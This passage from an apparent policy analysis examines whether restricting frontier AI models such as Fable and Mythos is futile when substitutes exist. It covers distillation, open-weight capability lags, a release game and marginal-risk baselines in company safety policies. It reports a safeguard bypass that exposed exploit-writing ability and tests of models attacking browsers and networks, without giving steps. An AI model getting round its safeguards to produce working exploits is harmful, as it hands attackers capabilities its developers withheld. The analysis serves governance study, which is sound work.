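Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested this claim more fully. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic also gave the exploit task to a wider group of models, and all of them succeeded. It named eight, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

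According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government let selected US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on rules for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

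Anthropic also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for their research. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

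### Was the capability really "widely available"?

Anthropic's argument needed an equivalent that people could get and that would stay available under the restriction.

There is good evidence that other models could do the demonstrated task. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result, but CyberScoop also reported that, by all accounts, the capabilities Amazon found were not cutting-edge. However, the order covered two entire models, and Anthropic never said that GPT-5.5 was their equal. In its post about the tests, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. It defended Fable by saying that the safeguards kept users from those abilities and that Amazon's technique had not reached them.

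Showing that other models can do the task demonstrated with a bypass doesn't show whether similar bypasses could expose more dangerous abilities. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced officials that bypasses exposing Fable's more dangerous abilities were coming soon. If that was their worry, a list of other models that could do the demonstrated task didn't address it. Anthropic's more relevant answer was that thousands of hours of testing had found no bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but it also thought that someone would probably find one eventually.

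Hardly anyone claimed that all of Mythos was available elsewhere. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Keven Knight, who runs the security company Talion, said that a Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, had just launched a platform that "mirrors Mythos". Knight gave no test results, and without them the two can't be treated as equivalent.

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of such bypasses. One criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models, which amounts to marginal risk. The others are how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low. But the scale rates bypasses that people have already found, so officials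 could not use it to judge how likely a worse one is.

Anthropic's case on access was strong. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models were on sale, and the order did not apply to them. Users in China, where Anthropic blocks its own products, could presumably use Kimi K2.7.

It is less clear whether this access would have lasted. Of the eight models Anthropic named, five were its own and two were OpenAI's. All seven were hosted models from American companies, so none would have counted as foreign availability, and the government could have restricted them as it had Fable and, less formally, GPT-5.6. Only Kimi K2.7 was largely beyond the government's control. But one such model is enough for the demonstrated task, so Anthropic's claim would have held even if the government had restricted every American model.

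The order therefore did almost nothing to keep the demonstrated ability from anyone who wanted it. It stopped people from using Fable and Mythos for up to eighteen days, including anyone who might have found a more serious bypass in that time, and it gave the government leverage over Anthropic. One result was the new classifier. When it blocks a request to Fable, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that could write the same exploit.

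## Would the substitutes for a withheld AI model exist without it?

Kimi K2.7, the only model on Anthropic's list that was largely beyond Washington's control, may owe some of its ability to Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of training on Claude's outputs. Four months later, Anthropic pointed to Kimi as an alternative, which is compatible with that accusation. Restricting Fable in June could not take Kimi K2.7 away from anyone, but if Moonshot learns from American models, cutting off its access to them could delay the next Kimi model.

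Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. They would probably exist even if their developers had no access to American hosted models, but some would probably arrive later or be less capable. Nobody has a good estimate of how much later.

### How many months behind?

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and hosted models as a lag, which is how long ago hosted models had the abilities that the best open-weight models have now. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. The difference in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months the previous October, according to its *Open-weight models*.

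Open-weight models lag further behind hosted ones on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 tests and, for each score, counts the months between the first hosted model to reach it and the first open-weight one. In 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. The difference may arise because developers let published questions into their training data or trained their models on similar ones. Part of it may also be measurement error, because people with private questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly.

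The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a similar contrast in DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI had chosen in advance, some of them private, V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek said that V4 was three to six months behind, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

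In hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one nearly seven months older. In October Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, but it used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

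### Behind on tests, but how far behind at doing harm?

An average lag can hide a much larger gap in one dangerous ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could write attacks for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code they liked in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, never did.

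The gap between K3 and the best American models can also matter less than it seems. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with their 28.5, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. However, the simulation had no defenders, and in a real network a failed attempt might alert them.

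The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. A criminal using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The weaker open model may therefore already be more useful to a criminal.

A model with older capabilities can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

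All these lags describe gaps that open-weight models have already closed. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability it saw in two American models in April 2026. The lags also do not show whether open-weight models depend on American ones. Open-weight developers might stay a few months behind because they copy each American model soon after it appears, or because they work independently with less computing power.

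### What American developers say Chinese companies took

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the developers used resellers to get around Anthropic's block on China, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

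Just Security reports that in the same month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond. Anthropic has said it traced the accounts in the February case through evidence such as internet addresses and shared payment methods, but the exchange counts are Anthropic's own figures.

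On July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the more specific charge that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3 and had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, as Quartz (2026) reported. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was common in both countries and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. DW reports that the ministry accused Washington of a double standard.

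The dates make the charge about Fable hard to believe in full. Because of the June shutdown, ordinary customers had only about 18 days to use Fable before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and Moonshot would have needed some of that time to train on what it collected. It may have had non-public access, though, and it could certainly have learned from older Claude models.

### How much ability does distillation account for?

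Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the American open model Olmo 3, tried to judge this from Anthropic's numbers in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He called DeepSeek's alleged use negligible. Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) between them, with MiniMax collecting most of these. That was enough to make a real difference, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training. On the same assumptions, the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would come to roughly 300 to 700 billion tokens.

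But the amount of text does not show how much a model learned from it. Developers mostly use another model's answers near the start of the later stages of training, to show their own model what good reasoning looks like. They then have it attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct answers. This stage requires their own computers and their own model's attempts, and it accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. Lambert concluded in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in the later training of Chinese models. After Kimi K3 came out, Lambert added in *How distillation is used today* that distillation was becoming less important and that Fable had probably had no effect on K3.

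Anthropic disagrees. In February it said that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Anthropic wants the government to act against its competitors and Lambert builds open models, work that often involves distillation.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to an estimate. It weakly suggests that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. For example, smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 needed several times less computing power to reach a given score on a science test, but at least hundreds of times less on a math test. This suggests that the savings depend heavily on the test. Olmo 3 used six times less training text than comparable models, but distillation was only one of the reasons.

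Epoch AI called this evidence "patchy", and there is no good estimate of how many months later Chinese open-weight models would arrive without distillation. To measure distillation's direct contribution, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the other model's outputs and publish the results.

Even that would overstate what developers would lose if Washington stopped distillation, because they would partly replace it, just as other mines replace some of the coal that one mine stops producing. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that China has plenty of experts who could create training data instead. Beren, whose own company also distills other developers' models, thinks Chinese companies prefer distillation because hiring people is slow and expensive. If so, losing distillation would slow them down and raise their costs but would not stop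 them.

### Research, software and chips

Cutting off access to hosted models would not stop rivals from learning what those models can do. After OpenAI showed with its o1 model that training a model to reason step by step worked, several other developers did the same within months, although OpenAI had published few details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. A competent rival may need little help beyond knowing that something is possible, and a developer can hardly sell a model while hiding what it can do.

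Shared software is even harder to withdraw. Developers in both countries use PyTorch, a free programming toolkit that began at Meta, and their existing copies would keep working under any new rule.

Ideas and training data also flow from China to the West, so American models can be derived supply too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that drew on Kimi to train its own model, Inkling, which was legal because Kimi's weights were public.

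Governments can restrict chips more effectively than the other inputs to a substitute model. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and doubts that distillation and copied ideas can make up a tenfold difference. Large-scale distillation also requires chips. So when a substitute appears may depend more on chip controls than on whether its developer can use Claude.

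### What would limiting access achieve?

If an open-weight model is partly derived from a hosted one, keeping other developers from distilling the hosted model slows the development of its substitute. The effect should be greatest for a new ability that no open-weight model has yet. Lambert gives the example of difficult physics problems. American models are far ahead on these, and a first batch of their answers would be especially useful to a rival. For older abilities, developers can distill open-weight models instead, and Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

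A hosted model's safeguards may also limit substitutes trained on its outputs. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 may be weak at hacking because Claude refuses advanced hacking requests, so K3 could not have been trained on Claude's answers to them. This guess is reasonable, and encouraging if true, but neither institute tested it.

GLM-5.2 does not fit the pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Z.ai was not among the companies Anthropic accused in February or June, so GLM-5.2 may depend less on Claude. Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) had already cited the previous GLM model's hacking skills to dispute a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models fall short of the originals.

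Distillers are hard to keep out. Anthropic reports that resellers replace each banned account with a new one, and Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation through scattered accounts while developers sell open access to their models. A developer could sell only to customers with verified identities, or keep its best model for a few partners, but every legitimate customer it turned away would have a reason to try an open-weight model.

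If the substitute is independent, that loss of customers may be the main effect. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how wide use of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, people had published over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Restricting American models could therefore produce induced supply by sending users to Chinese ones. The effect may be modest, though, because a company that downloads a free model and runs it privately sends the model's developer neither money nor data.

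### The American argument in July 2026

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, news reports said that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would have restricted the substitutes themselves. On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organizations, including Meta and Microsoft, published an open letter. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) called the letter an effort to head off restrictions.

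Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights increase competition, give customers control and let defenders use models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow laws against unlawful copying. Their warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas" is a claim about induced supply, meaning that restriction leads others to supply more. The warning applies better to limits on American open models than to a ban on Chinese ones, because the Chinese models are already developed overseas.

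Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His objection to the reported proposal is a sound use of the availability argument. Forbidding legitimate American businesses to use a model would not keep it from criminals, who are unlikely to be among those businesses, or stop the Chinese military from using models that nobody outside China has seen. Anthropic instead wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei wrote that distillation cannot put China ahead but can bring it "within a few months" of the American frontier. He did not estimate how far behind China would be without distillation.

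OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that OpenAI, Amazon and more than a hundred other companies had also backed the letter by August. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with those models, so each company's position matches its interests, although neither wanted a ban.

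Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that administration officials defended open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation while accusing Moonshot of theft. That distinction would let them punish particular companies without cutting American users off from open models in general.

### Beijing decides too

The American debate largely assumed that China would keep releasing its models. In a speech on July 17, President Xi Jinping said China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also called for security and control, and Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

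The Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it presumably considered their risks acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change that judgment, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the largest models can need millions of dollars of hardware. A threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems more likely to change it.

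On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

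The draft therefore doesn't affect existing open-weight models, but it seems to let officials review a restricted model before its developer publishes it. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July can keep it, but the release of its successor would also depend on Beijing's permission.

Companies also change their minds about whether to release open models. Baidu began releasing them after DeepSeek's success. But Epoch AI saw signs by April 2026 that Alibaba was moving toward closed models, and Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open models, had also reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first.

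### Would open models keep coming whatever Washington did?

There is a good case that the substitutes would exist anyway. Only one capable developer has to keep publishing models, and several Chinese companies have the skill to build them. Lambert credits these companies with excellent systems for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training that distillation cannot replace. Developers can also train new models on the outputs of those already public, or use the public models as starting points.

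Chinese developers also have reasons to publish that do not depend on American policy. Webster observes that open releases attract investors, talented staff and users around the world. They also help a company that is short of chips, because users can run the model on their own computers. The chip controls may have made Chinese developers more willing to give their models away. Beijing also benefits, because cheap open models put pressure on American companies' high prices.

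If Beijing did stop the releases, weaker models would still be available. Mistral in France and several American companies also publish model weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an independent index, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6. Washington could restrict the American models, but it has much less control over Mistral.

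This makes it very likely that people will be able to download better models next year than they can today. But the availability argument assumes a fixed supply, which means that equally good models would arrive just as soon with the restriction in place. If distillation even halves the computing needed, losing it would probably hinder a developer short of chips.

Mythos 5 may provide a test of how much open-weight models depend on distillation for their hacking abilities. Few people have had access to its strongest hacking abilities, so distillers should have had little chance to copy them. If open-weight models acquire those abilities as quickly as they caught up before, distillation probably matters little for hacking. In October 2026 the best open-weight models were still at a level that hosted models had reached before Mythos 5 existed.

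## What happens when every supplier points to the others?

If one developer withholds a model, a rival may still publish an equal one that it built without copying. But the rival's decision may depend on what it expects the first developer to do. If each releases because it expects the other to, each can correctly say that an equal model is available elsewhere, even though neither release was inevitable.

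Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models that criminals could misuse. Each must decide whether to release its model without knowing what the other will do. Each score below combines a company's profit with its concern for public safety. Alder's score comes first.

| | Birch holds back | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alder releases | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

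If Birch holds back, Alder does better by holding back too (3 instead of 2). If Birch releases, Alder does better by releasing (1 instead of 0), because criminals will have a model anyway and holding back would only lose Alder customers. Birch is in the same position. The outcome is therefore stable if both hold back or if both release, since neither company would gain by changing its decision alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

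Suppose Alder and Birch both release. Alder says that holding back would have been pointless because Birch was releasing. This is true in a narrow sense, since Birch would still have released if Alder had quietly changed its mind. But Birch released only because it expected Alder to, and it gives the same explanation, so each company's claim is true only because both companies act on it.

Restraint can therefore change the outcome only if the rival learns of it in time and believes it. With these scores, Alder should hold back if it thinks Birch is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. It is harder to be that confident that every other company will hold back when there are more of them, just as 20 biology teams are less likely than two to all hold back a dangerous result.

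Now suppose Birch would score 4 instead of 2 by releasing alone, perhaps because it cares less about the harm and would win the whole market. Birch then releases regardless of what Alder does or promises, so Alder's claim about Birch is true. But Birch still scores 3 if both hold back and only 1 if both release, so it has a reason to accept a law that binds both.

Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, because each ends with two companies releasing and pointing to each other. The best evidence is probably what a company did when it was ahead and nobody else could supply the same thing. Its statements about its rivals are weaker evidence, since a company that wants to release has an interest in calling them unstoppable.

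### If someone else would do it anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a larger one.

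Fractions do not settle every case. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Derek Parfit discussed a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Both gunmen belong to such a group, and so would Alder and Birch.

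Some courts reason in a similar way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a hypothetical worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a deadly cancer. Each mine owner could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, because the other four took none. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable.

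The best reply is that refusing to take part can mean giving up a lot just to keep one's own record clean. If the other gunman is certain to fire, putting down the gun does nothing for the victim. A developer that holds back while an equal model goes out anyway gives up revenue, and perhaps also the influence and safety research that the revenue would have paid for. Someone who cares more about the victims than about their own record may reasonably ask what refusing would achieve. But this reply works only if the other party's decision is fixed, so it is a poor answer for Alder if its rival is waiting to see what Alder does.

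### The argument in company safety policies

Many AI developers publish policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Williams and colleagues counted 13 developers with such policies in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

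OpenAI's clause was the most carefully limited. If another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that this would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Two companies that both followed this rule could not drive each other's safeguards down, because neither could lower its safeguards to the other's level. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

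Google DeepMind wrote that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon made a similar comparison, which might also include other models.

Meta's test came closest to the gunmen's defense. A model reached Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, the test would put neither of two equally dangerous models at the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

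The companies have a reasonable case. Safeguards take time and money, and they do little to protect the public if criminals can easily switch to an equally capable model without them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic described the risk it would add in that situation as "small". It also promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may also fear losing business to less careful rivals, although none of the six gave this as a reason.

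### Would the total risk really stay the same?

Williams and colleagues at GovAI list three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse, even if the two models are equally capable: bad actors already know about the rival's risky model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using both models together. The team considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a criminal may already have an account with a well-known model but never have heard of the rival's.

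The company also has to know that its rival's safeguards are weaker, but rivals keep some of theirs secret. Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

The argument is weaker still for harm that nobody intends. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people it hurts depends on how many use it. A second chatbot that does the same adds victims among people who would not have used the first.

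The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares the reasoning to that of a badly run virus laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. But a correct calculation would not justify running that laboratory, because a second such laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first. One has about an 11 percent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two together have about a 21 percent chance.

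The excuse that others would cause the harm anyway becomes more convincing as the danger from those others grows. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing the same disaster. The total risk is 99.2 percent, and if one developer stopped, it would still be 96 percent. Each can truthfully say that it adds only about 3 percentage points, even though the three together create the entire risk.

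Williams and colleagues also worry that standards could fall over time, even if every company measures risk correctly. One company might weaken its safeguards, and the rest might quickly follow to stay competitive. Or many companies might each make a small reduction that seems justified by itself, without anyone considering the total.

### Anthropic changes its default

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. But Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was binding.

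Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that language. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

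Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety and put more emphasis on competitiveness. One company might also be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had found that the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

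An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in response to competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that only it will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
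- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold if automated research is a likely cause. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if at least one capable competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries it most. Since April, however, the appendix has included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

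Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's new policy reverses the default. The company used to start from strong future safeguards and would lower them only if competitors lacked similar ones. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

The default matters because companies seldom know exactly what their rivals are doing. If Alder and Birch each use strong safeguards until they have proof that the other does not, both start with strong safeguards and keep them. Weak safeguards persist in the same way if each company defaults to them until it has proof that the other's are strong. Both outcomes are stable, and the companies' preferences are the same in each.

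Anthropic could answer that some of its rivals would go ahead regardless, and that a stricter default would then harm it a lot and achieve little. That may be true of some companies, and Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not follow. They still feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

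Anthropic has restricted its own use of the comparison with competitors. If it considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

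But the July policy defines this reasoning as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling these risks unavoidable assumes that what others supply is fixed. That assumption holds for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but it may not hold for a rival's next release, especially if the rival is using Anthropic's policy to decide how careful to be.

### Baselines that move

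A company can make its next release look harmless by comparing it with its own earlier releases as well as its competitors'. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga (2025) contrast a baseline without modern AI, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that with the newer baseline, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

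Suppose a developer may release a model if it raises the yearly risk of some disaster by no more than 5 percent over the riskiest model already available. Ten models in a row each add exactly 5 percent to the last. All ten pass, but the total risk is now

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start, a rise of 63 percent. After 15 releases it has more than doubled. If the developer had measured every model against the original baseline, the second would already have failed, because it brings the total rise to just over 10 percent.

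Whether a 63 percent rise is tolerable depends on the starting risk. It could take a yearly risk from 0.01 percent to about 0.016 percent, or from 10 percent to about 16 percent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. It also warns against counting the future risk expected from competitors. If companies counted it, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

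*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warns that total risk could grow exponentially. It rejects letting a developer justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that developers use a variety of baselines, including human performance, so a developer that chooses one after seeing its test results could pick whichever makes its model look safest.

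A moving baseline is still the right way to judge what a single release will change. If the ninth model is already on people's computers, withholding an equally capable tenth achieves little. The problem is making this judgment ten times without ever asking whether the combined effect of the releases is acceptable.

### What does the EU Code allow?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It explicitly accepts the availability argument in one place. Developers must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous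 task. Each stronger open-weight release also exempts more models.

The Code has no such exemption for safeguards against misuse and accidents. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. This wording suggests that developers can't use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. However, they write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Williams and colleagues, one of whom was a vice-chair for the drafting of the Code, think it is unclear whether those criteria may refer to competitors.

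The Code also lets developers give outside evaluators less access to a model if it is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". European transport regulators similarly require that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Comparing companies can therefore raise standards if the rule makes them match a safe competitor instead of a careless one.

### Fixed baselines, caps and conditional promises

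The simplest way to stop risk from gradually rising is to keep the baseline fixed. Anthropic already does this for one threshold. Under its July policy, it judges whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

But a fixed baseline becomes less useful with age. By 2030, a comparison with 2023 might rule out a model even though people had been using more dangerous ones for years and blocking it would protect hardly anyone. Developers could report both the rise in risk since 2023 and the rise over what is available now. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers at least state which baseline they use, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

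A regulator could instead cap the total. If the cap were 20 percent above the starting level, the first three releases in the example would pass, raising the total by about 16 percent, and the fourth would fail. The fourth developer could fairly complain that its model added no more than the others, and developers would have a reason to rush to be among the first three. Governments have dealt with similar problems in pollution control by auctioning a limited number of permits.

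A cap also requires someone to measure the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that this is harder than measuring the difference between two models, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. Open-weight releases would use up part of the cap permanently. If the risk estimate proved too low, regulators could demand stronger safeguards only on hosted models.

Conditional promises suit companies like Alder and Birch, because each wants to hold back if the other does. But if each promises "I will if you will" and waits for the other to go first, both can end up releasing. One solution is an agreement that binds nobody until enough others have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the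 restricted chemicals, so a government could ratify without fear of acting alone. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave even reluctant governments a reason to join.

AI companies could likewise promise safeguards that take effect once a certain number of named rivals have signed, although competition law might limit what they could agree to. They would need outside auditors to check that everyone complied. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, so a single secretive company could keep it from ever applying. The promise would be easier to trigger if only four of five rivals had to comply. That might work well enough for hosted models if the fifth company lacked the computing power to serve everyone, but it would not for open-weight models.

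## How should a decision-maker judge whether a restriction is futile?

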